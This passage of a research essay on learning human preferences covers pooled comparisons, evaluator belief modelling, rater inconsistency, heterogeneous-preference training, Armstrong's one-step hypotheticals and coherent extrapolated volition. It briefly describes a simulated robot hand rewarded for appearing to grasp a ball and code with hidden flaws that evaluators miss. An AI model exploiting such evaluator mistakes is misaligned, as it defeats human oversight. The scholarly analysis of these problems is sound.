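| C or B | 5% | 88% | 46% | −0.14 |
| A or C | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |

Clip C is the same as clip A except that it takes one more step, so the difference between their leads over B should equal the penalty for a step. That difference is only about 0.29, although Ines and Tomas both put the penalty at 1. Comparing A and C directly gives the correct figure, so no single pair of functions (r, V) can fit all three rows.

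The figure is too low because Ines and Tomas disagree strongly about where the clips lead. Each is already fairly sure which clip is better, so one extra step rarely changes either person's choice. A system trained on these pooled choices will estimate that people care very little about speed.

This does harm mainly because it shrinks rewards only in comparisons where people expect different things from the endings. If it shrank every reward equally, the robot would still have the same priorities. Suppose Ines and Tomas also agree that a scratch on the floor deserves a penalty of 1 point, and the system learns this from pairs of clips with the same ending. It will learn the right penalty for a scratch but too small a penalty for a step. The robot will then take three extra steps to avoid a scratch, when both of them would think avoiding it worth no more than one.

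The error can be worse if different people see different clips. If Ines makes all the choices between A and B, and Tomas makes all those between C and B, A will beat B only 12% of the time, while C will beat B 88%. Clip C will look 4 points better than clip A, so the system will infer that people like it when the robot wastes time. Assigning clips to people at random prevents this error, but not the shrinkage.

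Pooled choices can even go round in a circle. Suppose three people with the same goal compare clips that differ only in how they end, and expect the following future rewards:

| Person | Ending X | Ending Y | Ending Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tomas | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A third colleague | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. With the usual randomness in their choices, each majority shrinks to about 53%. In the study of voting, such cycles are known to arise when people want different things, but here they arise only because people expect different things. Each person can satisfy the alignment axiom with the future they imagine, but no single imagined future could produce the group's choices.

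Engineers could instead fit one shared reward function and a separate V for each person. This would solve the problem in the treasure example, but it assumes that people have the same goals. If engineers also fitted a separate reward function for each person, they could in principle find out whether people disagree about goals or expectations, which they cannot learn from the Oslo question. But that would take a lot of data. The simulation needed 15,000 choices for one person and 25 cells. In several of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, each person compared 50 pairs of clips, so it would take 300 such people to provide that many choices.

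An easier approach is to ask people what they expect to happen next, as Manski recommended for economic choices, and group those with similar expectations. However, people may adjust their answers to fit choices they have already made.

### When the evaluator misreads what the machine did

Ines and Tomas saw correctly what the robot did and disagreed about what would follow. People can also be wrong about what has already happened. In a 2017 example, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded it because they thought it had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball.

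Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose handling such mistakes by modelling what the evaluator believes the machine did. They assume that she thinks in terms of features, such as whether a program works, and gives each feature a weight. The true value of a behaviour is the weighted sum of its features. Her rating uses the same weights but applies them to the features she believes are present.

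In a simplified version of one of their examples, an evaluator gives 3 points to computer code that works, adds 1 point if it is simple and subtracts 5 if it has a security flaw.

| Code | Actual features | What she believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Works | Works | 3 |
| Q | Works, simple | Works, simple | 4 |
| R | Works, hidden flaw | Works | 3 |
| S | Works, obvious flaw | Works, flawed | −2 |

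Suppose a designer has the evaluator's ratings of P, Q and R, knows about the security flaw in R and assumes that she noticed it. Because she rated R the same as P, he will conclude that she doesn't mind security flaws. A designer who knows that she missed the flaw will realise that these ratings provide no information about the weight she gives to security flaws, which could be −5, 0 or even +5.

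Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of all differences between the true values of behaviour and other values that would have produced the same ratings:

ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ 𝒱)

Here E turns weights into ratings, so ker(E) contains every change in the weights that leaves all the ratings the same. 𝒱 contains the weights the designer considers possible, and Λ turns weights into the values of actual behaviour. With only P, Q and R, any change to the weight of a security flaw belongs to the ambiguity.

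A belief model is complete if it leaves no ambiguity. Adding code S makes this one complete. The evaluator notices the flaw in S and scores it 5 points lower than P, so the flaw's weight must be −5. She still misreads R, but that no longer matters because the designer knows she does. More generally, a model is complete if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations the evaluator believes she has seen.

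This solution requires the designer to know which features the evaluator cares about, how far each is present in any behaviour, and what she believes when she sees each example. He can be ignorant only of the weights she gives those features. In the example, he has to know about the hidden flaw in R, which may be the kind of thing he hired her to find.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody will have such exact knowledge, so they prove a result that needs a weaker condition. A designer can use a different model if it "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can. If the covering model is also complete, it leads to the correct values. But a more flexible model may have more ambiguity and so need more examples. For future experiments, they propose building covering models from large pretrained AI systems, which may already represent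 many of the features people care about.

Their theory also describes a single evaluator, and pooling several people's ratings causes a similar problem. Suppose Ines spots the flaw in R and rates it −2, while Tomas misses it and rates it 3. The average is 0.5. A designer who assumes they both saw the flaw will compare this average with 3 for code P and infer a weight of −2.5 for the flaw, half the true weight. If only one evaluator in ten spots the flaw, the designer will infer −0.5. The inferred weight depends on how many people noticed the flaw as well as how much they minded it.

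But if he knows who noticed, the disagreement is useful. He can get the correct weight of −5 from Ines's rating of R, even without code S.

### Getting people to choose as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose so that their choices fit the model, rather than finding a model that fits the choices. Their participants watched clips of a van in a grid. The van usually lost 1 point per move, gained 50 for reaching the destination, and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. All participants learned these rules and practised driving before they compared any clips.

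The researchers tried three kinds of change:

- **What people saw.** Some participants saw each clip's partial return, and others saw its regret.
- **What they learned.** Some learned to calculate the "score so far" and choose by it. Others learned to choose by the "biggest possible final score", which adds the most that the van could still earn. When clips have the same start and chance plays no part, this gives the same choices as regret.
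- **What the researchers asked.** The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret, which reflected "better decision-making".

The table shows the share of choices that the target model predicted correctly, assuming no random errors.

| Change | Target model | People in changed group | Without the change | With the change |
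|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the figures | Partial return | 39 | 49% | 75% |
| Showed the figures | Regret | 43 | 56% | 76% |
| Taught the method | Partial return | 10 | 54% | 76% |
| Taught the method | Regret | 10 | 69% | 75% |
| Taught the method, then used a new game | Partial return | 10 | 60% | 86% |
| Taught the method, then used a new game | Regret | 10 | 73% | 73% |
| Changed the question | Partial return | 9 | 55% | 65% |
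| Changed the question | Regret | 9 | 70% | 69% |

Showing people the figures had a large effect, although the researchers did not tell them to use the figures. But engineers normally don't know the reward function that the figures come from, so this method could not work in practice. For partial return, teaching was nearly as effective as showing the figures. It helped less with regret, which already predicted people's choices fairly well. The wording of the question had a clear effect only for partial return.

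In another version of the game, tunnels took the van to random places. Two reworded questions in this version did not significantly shift choices towards the models they were meant to encourage, though one of them significantly shifted choices towards a different model.

Most of these groups were very small, and the statistical tests compared hundreds of choices, many made by the same few people. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the main teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment, because they failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The results therefore describe people who understood the game well.

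In most cases, the changes also helped the system learn a reward function that led to nearly optimal driving. The exception was teaching people to use partial return in the original game. Their choices fitted the model much better, but the system often learned poor reward functions from them, probably because most pairs of clips had the same number of steps. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change the comparison between clips of equal length, but it turns a penalty of 1 per move into a gain of 1, so a van might score more by never finishing. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early.

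### Removing the disagreement or choosing the scenario for everyone

Teaching people to use partial return could remove the effect of continuation beliefs. If Ines and Tomas consider only the steps in the clips, both will usually choose A, and the system will learn that each step lowers the return by 1. They don't have to agree about the walls because neither has to imagine what comes next.

But the system then learns only about what the clips show. Neither A nor B reaches the treasure, so the choice between them doesn't show whether Ines and Tomas want it. Engineers would need clips long enough to include everything people care about, which is hard when the consequences take years to appear.

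People may also dislike choosing by the score so far. Participants who learned to do so rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who learned to use the biggest possible final score. In training, the first group was told to ignore signs that the van might score more later. Their choices were easier for the system to interpret, but may have been further from what they would have chosen on their own.

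People who learn to look ahead can still expect different outcomes if they have different beliefs about the game. Tomas could learn to calculate the biggest possible final score perfectly and still give 8 for clip A, because he thinks the row wraps round. Someone would have to teach him about the walls before he agreed with Ines. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explained the game to everyone and excluded people who had not understood it. They did this before they tried to influence anyone's choices, so their experiments did not test whether the training would work among people with different beliefs about the world. They also told participants which outcomes earned points, so the participants' own values played little part.

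Standardising the scenario is a reasonable way to learn about values, and Dafoe and colleagues tried it in their surveys about democracies. But if the designers are wrong about the walls, everyone they teach will make the same mistake, and no disagreement will alert the designers to it. Asking which path reflects "better decision-making" is also risky because it encourages people to judge the decision by their own beliefs about the map, even when the clip shows how it turned out. In that case, as with Tomas and the wall, none of the three models will reliably recover their goals.

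Comparing clips that end in the same state avoids much of the problem of differing expectations, and nobody has to tell people what to imagine. It works well for learning how much people mind a step or a scratch on the floor. But it is little use for comparing two replies to a question about chest pain, where people may choose one because they expect it to lead to a different outcome for the patient.

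## Telling different readings from different values in human ratings

Two raters who disagree about a reply to someone with chest pain may be picturing different patients, or they may want different things for the same patient. One of them may also have no settled view and would answer differently tomorrow. Chatbot developers usually combine ratings without finding out why the raters disagree, although each cause calls for a different remedy.

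### Four kinds of rating

RLHF assumes that each rater has a preference, that the rating task captures it, and that combining many ratings recovers the true signal. Critics have mostly attacked the last assumption, because an average can hide real differences in values. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions the first two. It draws on decades of survey research, starting with a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times had little to do with each other.

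Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four kinds:

| Kind | What the rater does | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | Gives a score because the task requires one | Ask again later and see whether the score changes for no plausible reason | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Preference constructed on the spot | Forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | Reword the item without changing its meaning and see whether the score changes | Improve the question and interpret the score cautiously |
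| Measurement artefact | Misreads the item or the scale, or pays too little attention | Look for scores that make no sense, or that change with the order of the items | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, which may still be forming | Check that scores are stable, fit the rater's related views and predict what she chooses | Use it for training |

The repeat test gives each rater a consistency score, the share of repeated items on which her two answers match. Ghafouri and colleagues count two answers on a scale from 0 to 100 as a match if they are within 15 points of each other. A rater whose answers match on 14 of 20 repeated items scores 0.7. A rater who chooses between two replies by tossing a coin will score about 0.5.

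The four kinds overlap, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings are sound, especially when one reply is clearly better than another. They worry more about ratings of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, which raters may never have thought about.

### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored the replies. They found 136 cases, among 683 pairs of very similar items, where the same rater gave scores at least 15 points apart. In more than half of these cases the two replies were not identical, so different scores might have been fair. They therefore focused on 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same, and the scores still differed by 35 points on average.

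They classified 25 of the 44 as showing no real attitude, including one rater's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same polite answer to "Hello". They classified 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. She could have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four were artefacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's question. They counted the last case as a genuine but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

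This classification depends on the researchers' judgement of what people could plausibly have views about. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like under "no real attitude", but their sorting rule nearly required this, so it isn't independent evidence for the categories. A rater might dislike stock greetings, or might score a greeting against other replies she has just seen. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined only inconsistent ratings, so they can't say how common each kind is overall.

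Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with a second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), whose raters were all in the United States and judged how harmful prompts were, not how good the replies were. They picked out seven pairs of similar prompts, which 100 people had rated. They considered three of the pairs equivalent in meaning, and on these, 16.7% of the pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. In each of the other four pairs, they considered one prompt more harmful, but 7.9% of the time a rater scored it more than 15 points lower than the milder one.

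In the most extreme case, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for a way to run a nuclear reactor while overriding its safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that she was reacting to the surface wording. But the second request asks how to "maximize reactor power output", and a rater might picture an engineer making that request and a saboteur making the first. On average, people scored the second request 15 points lower. Some of the raters who seem to construct their preferences may therefore have stable values but imagine a different person behind each wording. Dafoe and colleagues found the same problem in surveys, where changing a label also changed what people assumed about a country.

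Rating a prompt for harm is a hypothetical judgement. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether an accurate and helpful response to each prompt would be harmful in the real world. To answer, people had to imagine both the response and what the user would do with it.

### What the 18.6% and the 13.2 points measure

The two best-known figures from this work come from a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme:

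inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme ÷ expected variance of an equally large random set of her scores

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across prompts in general. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than raters above the median. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

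The researchers then simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority view on whether its harm score was above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed results list 17 reversals when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the other half did, but don't give the total number of prompts.

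The paper's abstract describes the 13.2 points as the shift in mean ratings caused by removing inconsistent raters. In the analysis, it is the gap in mean ratings between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the mean by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

Neither figure measures how many raters interpreted the question differently. They don't even measure how often raters changed their minds, because the ratio compares a rater's scores for different prompts. Suppose a rater gives 5 to a question about where a chief executive went to college and 80 to a request for a schoolchild's personal details. Her privacy scores vary a lot, but she may still have a clear view of privacy. A rater who gives every privacy prompt about 85 will look more consistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent"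 raters seemed stricter.

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias towards leniency among unstable raters. They leave open whether removing such raters produces a better chatbot. If some of the lenient raters were imagining more innocent users, removing them would discard one reading of the question and treat the remaining readings as if everyone shared them.

### How often people disagree with themselves

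Asking people exactly the same question several times gives a cleaner measure of instability. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with choices about who should receive a donated kidney. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients, described by eight features such as the number of children who depended on them, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many years of life they stood to gain.

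Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients in a new order each time. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time. They did so less often in the two easiest pairs, where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, than in pairs where the features were evenly split.

This instability is the baseline for any claim that people differ from one another. If two people have identical tendencies and each departs from the usual choice 6% of the time, they will disagree in 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 11%, of cases. If each departs from it 20% of the time, they will disagree in 32%. Two raters who disagree on about a third of hard cases may therefore have the same tendencies.

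The way to find a real difference is to compare two rates: how often answers from different people disagree, and how often two answers from the same person do. Suppose Ines picks patient A with probability 0.9 each time and Tomas picks A with probability 0.5. Their answers will differ 50% of the time. Two of Ines's own answers will differ 18% of the time and two of Tomas's 50%, an average of 34%. The excess is 16 percentage points. In general, if the two probabilities are p and q,

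disagreement between people − average disagreement within a person = (p − q)².

Here that is 0.4² = 0.16. The excess is zero only if both people have the same tendency.

The figures of 6% to 20% are probably a little low, because the researchers worked out each person's usual choice from the same few answers. Someone who chose all six answers by tossing a coin would, on average, seem to depart from their usual choice only 34% of the time, rather than 50%.

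Some of the changes may also be reasonable. Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often on cases they found difficult and when they took more of the features into account, so they do not regard the instability as pure noise. They also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models differed more as the time between sessions grew. Some people simplified their rule over time and considered fewer features. A developer should presumably follow a person's later answer if she has thought harder about kidneys, but not if she was just tired.

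People could also have changed what they imagined. Someone reading about a patient with a past violent crime might imagine a bar fight on Monday and a murder on Thursday. Researchers could not detect this from the participants' choices, so some of the within-person instability may come from differences in the imagined scenario.

### Raters who always read "helpful" the same way

Even if each rater is perfectly consistent, they may be answering different questions. Suppose a form asks raters how helpful a reply is. Ines takes "helpful" to mean informative, and Tomas takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When a reply gives a worried user accurate facts in a cold tone, Ines scores it 90 and Tomas scores it 40.

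If the developer repeats the item a month later or changes the order of the replies, Ines will still give 90 and Tomas 40. Their scores for other replies will follow the same pattern, because Ines always rewards information and Tomas always rewards comfort. Both preferences are real, but the form records them as opinions about the same quality. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance.

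A test that rewords the question might detect a difference in reading by accident and then misclassify it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking whether a reply "assists the user effectively" as an equivalent way of asking whether it is helpful. If Tomas doesn't consider comfort a form of assistance, his score will change. The test would then count him as someone who makes up preferences on the spot, although he reads each phrase consistently.

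Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools for this problem, including interviews about how raters understood the question and tests for differential item functioning. In these tests, researchers match people from two groups on their other answers and check whether the groups still respond differently to one item. For example, raters in two countries might agree about which replies are accurate and which are kind, yet call different ones helpful. That would suggest that "helpful" means different things in the two countries. But comparing countries will miss the difference between Ines and Tomas if their two readings are equally common in each country.

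Different readings can also be hard to separate from different values. Tomas might understand that "helpful" covers both information and comfort, but give more weight to comfort. The developer could ask him and Ines to rate each reply separately for information and comfort, then say which reply the user should get. If their separate ratings match but they still choose different replies, they disagree about how much each quality matters.

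### What people mean by "truthful"

PRISM participants' descriptions of the chatbot they wanted give some direct evidence of different readings. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who each described in a few sentences how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of them, followed by a helpful and friendly manner, requested by 23%.

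Most people who wanted truthfulness only used words like "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained further meant different things. Some wanted the chatbot to gather information from all sides and let them decide. Others wanted reliable sources and expert consensus, or claims that had passed peer review. Some wanted it to say unpopular or politically incorrect things. These requests can conflict, since an answer that covers all sides would include views that an answer based on expert consensus would leave out.

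*PRISM-X* (2026) likewise distinguishes wanting a chatbot's statements to be correct, wanting it not to lie, and wanting it to admit when it is uncertain. The reply "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912" satisfies the last of these even if the right year is 1921.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward function is unlikely to capture what these people want. But they don't report how many people held each view of truth, and they note that the answers reflect what came to mind first, so someone who asked for sources may also want to hear all sides. The analysis therefore shows that people use "truthful" to mean different things, but not how many would disagree about an actual reply. On most factual questions, they might well all give the same score.

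The researchers ran into the same problem. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and agreement between the two coders was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement seemed to come from the coders consistently interpreting codes such as "Helpful, Friendship & Love" in different ways. People who code values for research can read the same label differently, so raters with a one-line instruction probably do too.

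Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the conversations. In two, the user picked the reply with the most factual errors. Another user dismissed accurate replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. All three may have wanted the truth as much as anyone. A system trained only on their choices could wrongly treat them as indifferent to it.

### Two raters and one question about chest pain

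Suppose Ines and Tomas score two replies to a user who writes only, "My chest hurts. What should I do?" One reply calmly suggests resting, and seeing a doctor if the pain continues. The other says to call an ambulance. Ines pictures a student who often has panic attacks, while Tomas pictures a seventy-year-old man with heart disease.

| Reply | Ines, picturing the student | Tomas, picturing the older man | Average |
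|---|---|---|---|
| Calming | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| Urgent | 40 | 95 | 67.5 |

Ines pictured a student and Tomas an older man. They have the same values, and would have given the same scores if they had pictured the same person. But the average scores favour the urgent reply, so a chatbot trained on them may send the student to hospital in a panic, which neither of them wants. Describing the user in the question would fix this. The disagreement also suggests that the best reply might ask about the user's age and symptoms, but the ratings can't show this unless the form includes such a reply.

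Averaging could still work if raters imagined the same mix of people as the chatbot's users. If half the users resemble the student and half resemble the older man, the averages are right for a chatbot that can't tell them apart. But nothing ensures this match, and five raters who all pictured students would teach the chatbot to calm everybody.

Now suppose the form describes the user as a man with a terminal illness who asks how long people in his condition usually live. Ines and Tomas both expect a frank answer to upset him but also help him plan. Ines cares more about the planning, so she scores the frank answer 80 and a gentler, vaguer one 50. Tomas cares more about the distress, so he scores them 40 and 60. The averages are 60 and 55.

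This is a value difference, and more detail about the man may not remove it. If the chatbot needs a single default, and Ines and Tomas represent similar numbers of users, the average is a reasonable compromise, though letting users choose would probably be better. Averaging would be a poor way to decide whether the chatbot may tell the man's family about his illness without his consent, because other people's preferences should not override his right to privacy.

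### What learning methods need to know about raters

Engineers have developed several ways to learn from people who want different things. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide people into types, each with its own reward function, and conclude that the natural target for a single chatbot is the average reward across the types.

The argument starts from the fact that choices reveal only differences in reward. If we add 5 points to the score one type of person gives every reply, that type still makes the same choices. The way we combine the types' scores should therefore not depend on such additions. Averaging meets this requirement because the addition raises every reply's average equally. Another rule is to compare each reply's lowest score from any type and choose the reply where that score is highest. This rule doesn't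 meet the requirement, because adding points to one type's scores can change which type gives the lowest score.

Standard training does not find this average. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply B by 1 point and 30% prefer reply A by 4 points. On average, A is ahead by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points. Under the usual model of choice, the first group picks A 27% of the time and the second 98%, so A wins 48% of all comparisons. A system that learns from the pooled choices will slightly favour B.

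More data of the same kind won't help, because a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent would also pick A 48% of the time. But the two populations can be told apart if the data show which answers came from the same person. If each person makes the choice twice, 34% of people in the divided population will pick A both times, compared with 23% in the indifferent one.

Shirali and colleagues examine how much information about raters different methods need:

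| What the developer knows | What is possible |
|---|---|
| Only the pooled choices, with no link to the rater | The average reward cannot be learned |
| Which pairs of choices came from the same rater | An approximate correction to standard training |
| How every type of rater answered each comparison | Training that finds the right policy with enough data, but only by using comparisons on which all types agree |
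| Enough answers to fit a separate reward model for each rater or type | The average can be calculated directly, at a higher cost in training and storage |

None of this information separates readings from values. In this framework, types differ only in their reward functions, so people who read "helpful" as "informative" would look like people who care more about information. Ines and Tomas would look like types with opposite preferences about chest pain. Even if a system had every answer they had given in cases where the user wasn't described, it might still not detect that they agree.

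Personalised models have the same limitation. *PluriHarms* reports that predictions tailored to individual raters were more accurate than predictions based on the consensus. That is good evidence that raters differ systematically, but a model can predict that Tomas will score calming replies low even if its data don't show whom he is picturing. A chatbot personalised for Tomas might then tell him to call an ambulance whenever he has a panic attack.

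### A study that could separate the two

To separate readings from values, researchers could show several hundred people the same pairs of chatbot replies in sessions a week apart. At first, the form would not describe the user. Later, it would describe the user in one of two ways, such as the student or the older man, in random order. Researchers would show each version twice to measure how often people disagree with themselves.

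The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | User not described | User described |
|---|---|---|
| Raters imagine different users but have the same values | People disagree with each other | People mostly agree about each user |
| Raters imagine the same user but have different values | People disagree with each other | People still disagree about that user |
| Raters have no settled view | People disagree with themselves about as much as with each other | People may become more consistent, or may not |

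Suppose that answers from different people differ 50% of the time without a description and 38% of the time with one, while answers from the same person differ 34% of the time in both cases. Adding the description reduces the gap between the two rates from 16 points to 4, so the missing description may account for about three-quarters of the excess disagreement between people.

A fall like this wouldn't be enough on its own, because the description might make one reply the obvious choice. The evidence would be more convincing if each person's original answer also matched their later answer about the user they had first imagined. Ines should have chosen the calming reply both at first and for the student, and Tomas's first answer should match his later answer for the older man. Researchers could also ask people, after they finished rating, whom they had pictured.

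To test whether raters read the criterion differently, the researchers could ask a random half of them only how helpful each reply is. The other half would first rate how informative and how comforting each reply is, then say which one this user should receive. If Ines and Tomas still chose differently after agreeing on everything else, that would be fairly strong evidence that their values differ.

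Such a study would be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that the most thorough checks, with repeated and reworded items, comparisons between groups and interviews, add at least 50% to the cost of collecting ratings. A developer could run them on a small sample and use the results to improve the form for everyone else. Even with a description, Ines and Tomas might disagree about the seventy-year-old because Ines assumes he lives with his daughter and Tomas assumes he lives alone. The remaining disagreement would therefore probably overstate the difference in their values.

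## Defining preferences by what a person would judge in other circumstances

Even if a form fully described the seventy-year-old man with chest pain, Ines and Tomas might still be tired or misinformed about heart disease when they rated the replies. Some researchers have therefore proposed defining what a person wants by what she would judge in other circumstances, such as after years of reflection or if she were asked a question that nobody has asked her. A machine would work out what she would say and act on that. Her judgment in those circumstances would define the machine's goal, so uncertainty about how to imagine them would also be uncertainty about what the machine should do.

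### One-step hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong, who studies how machines could learn human values, starts from the fact that people have very few preferences in mind at any moment. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about her politics or her taste in music, though she could bring either to mind if a friend asked. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he tries to define these preferences exactly, using four ingredients:

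1. The person thinks with a mental model, M, which contains various properties. When Ines thinks about Oslo, the properties might be where she lives, whether her husband is with her and whether her father is ill.
2. A state fixes some of these properties and leaves the others open, as in "in Oslo, husband with her". Another function links each state to the possible worlds that fit it.
3. A judgement, J, compares two states. J(s, t) is positive if she prefers s to t and negative if she prefers t, and its size gives the strength of the preference. Swapping the states reverses the sign, so J(s, t) = −J(t, s). J covers only some pairs of states, because there are many she has never compared.
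4. A prompt, h, is anything brief that would make her think with some model and judge within it, such as a question from a friend, an email or something on television. A map, f, takes each possible prompt to the model and judgement it would produce: f(h) = (M, J).

Armstrong's example of a model is gossip about which of four friends are sleeping together and who knows about it. Someone who values honesty would judge a situation worse if one of the friends believed something false. She doesn't have to say so, because the definition requires only that the prompt would make her think it. Nobody could try every prompt on a real person, so the machine would have to estimate f.

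The notation nearly matches the distinction between scenario differences, which would lie in M, and value differences, which would lie in J. But if Ines's model has no property for whether her husband finds work, "In Oslo, husband with her" covers both worlds where he has a job and worlds where he doesn't. Her judgement then depends on which of these she expects, so J would include a belief about the Norwegian labour market that would look like a value.

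Armstrong accepts that f will contain many contradictions. Phrasing a question differently may trigger a different model of the same issue, or a different judgement within the same model, and people's answers may also depend on when they are asked and by whom.

He keeps the prompts short to avoid changing the person. A machine that could hold long conversations with her, even imaginary ones, would have too much power to alter the values it was supposed to discover. For the same reason, each prompt has to be the first she receives in some limited period, such as a week, so that the machine estimates something close to her initial reaction.

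Some prompts, called "one-step hypotheticals", would raise issues the person had never considered. For example, she might be asked what she would think about the rights of Neanderthals if explorers found a living tribe. The problem would be new to her, but she would be no smarter or better informed than she is now.

One reader asked whether such a question reveals a hidden preference or forces the person to make a choice, which she might then stick to in order to stay consistent. Armstrong replied that it does a bit of both. He wasn't worried that people would rationalise their answers later, because the machine would not actually ask them most of the questions. He also expected more contradictions about Neanderthals than about everyday matters, but thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative. That seems right if the pattern shows which considerations matter to the person,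 but if she constructs a preference on the spot, it may show only how the wording of the questions affects her answers.

Another reader doubted the rule that swapping two states reverses the sign, because a person may prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow. We could repair the rule by adding the day to each state, so that her preference depends on the circumstances. The reader accepted this but worried that such a simple preference had a condition so easy to miss, because a machine built on the same notation could fail to account for others. He also doubted that preferences exist in the mind, and thought the word might just name patterns in what people do.

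### The price of a violin

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines a machine that estimates how much a person would pay for a small violin. In theory, it considers her answers to many possible questions, worded differently and asked at different times. The answers vary widely, with a mean of about 5.5, and depend on the time of day and on whether the question describes the violin, accurately, as "handmade".

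The mean is therefore only one candidate for the true price. Suppose, with made-up figures, that six morning answers average 5, four midday answers average 5.5 and two evening answers average 7. The mean of all twelve is

(6 × 5 + 4 × 5.5 + 2 × 7) ÷ 12 = 5.5.

If the machine weights each time of day equally, to make up for the small number of evening answers, the price rises to (5 + 5.5 + 7) ÷ 3, or about 5.8. If it uses only her evening answers, on the grounds that her evening self represents her best, the price is 7. Armstrong thinks the choice should depend on her meta-preferences, or preferences about her own preferences. For instance, she might not want to trust decisions she makes late at night.

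He also wonders whether her liking for handmade objects is strong and genuine or just a passing warm feeling. Another possibility is that the word changes the violin she pictures. Without it, she may imagine a cheap factory-made one. Her two answers would then be sensible prices for two different violins, and their average would be the right price for neither. To find out, the machine would have to look at her mental models as well as her prices.

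A real machine without a good model of her brain could ask only one or two questions before her attitude to the violin changed. Armstrong suggests that it could learn how her valuations of other objects vary and apply the same pattern to the violin. If she usually offers 20% more in the evening, the machine could estimate from an evening offer of 6 that she would have offered about 5 earlier in the day.

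Armstrong described the answers after the first one or two as tainted. One reader asked whether the earlier answers might be the tainted ones, since we usually expect opinions to improve with thought. If so, a machine that looks only for first reactions will preserve people's mistakes along with their values. Other proposals therefore let the imagined person think for much longer.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

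The best known of these is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which describes what a very powerful AI should aim for. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that his "volition" is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

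Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to all of humanity and to much larger changes than learning where a diamond is. Its definition has several clauses, and each leaves something for a designer to decide.

| Clause | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | People have correct beliefs, as Fred would if he knew about box B | Which facts they learn, in what order and how vividly |
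| Thought faster | They have thought for longer or more cleverly | How much longer, and about what |
| Were more the people they wished they were | They have grown out of traits they reject in themselves | Which of their wishes about themselves count when these conflict |
| Had grown up farther together | They have developed in one another's company | Which influences on one another to include |
| Wishes converge and cohere | The AI acts where wishes are predictable and people broadly agree | How much agreement is enough |
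| Extrapolated and interpreted as they wish | People's own wishes decide what the process considers and how it may be rewritten | Which version of them decides this at the start |

The clause about the people we wish we were does the most to change a person's values rather than her beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others. His real reason is that he hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. This treats Fred's wish to be free of hatred as more truly his own than the hatred. Most people would agree in Fred's case, but the principle is harder to apply to a woman who on some days wishes she were less attached to her family and more ambitious, and on other days wishes the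 reverse.

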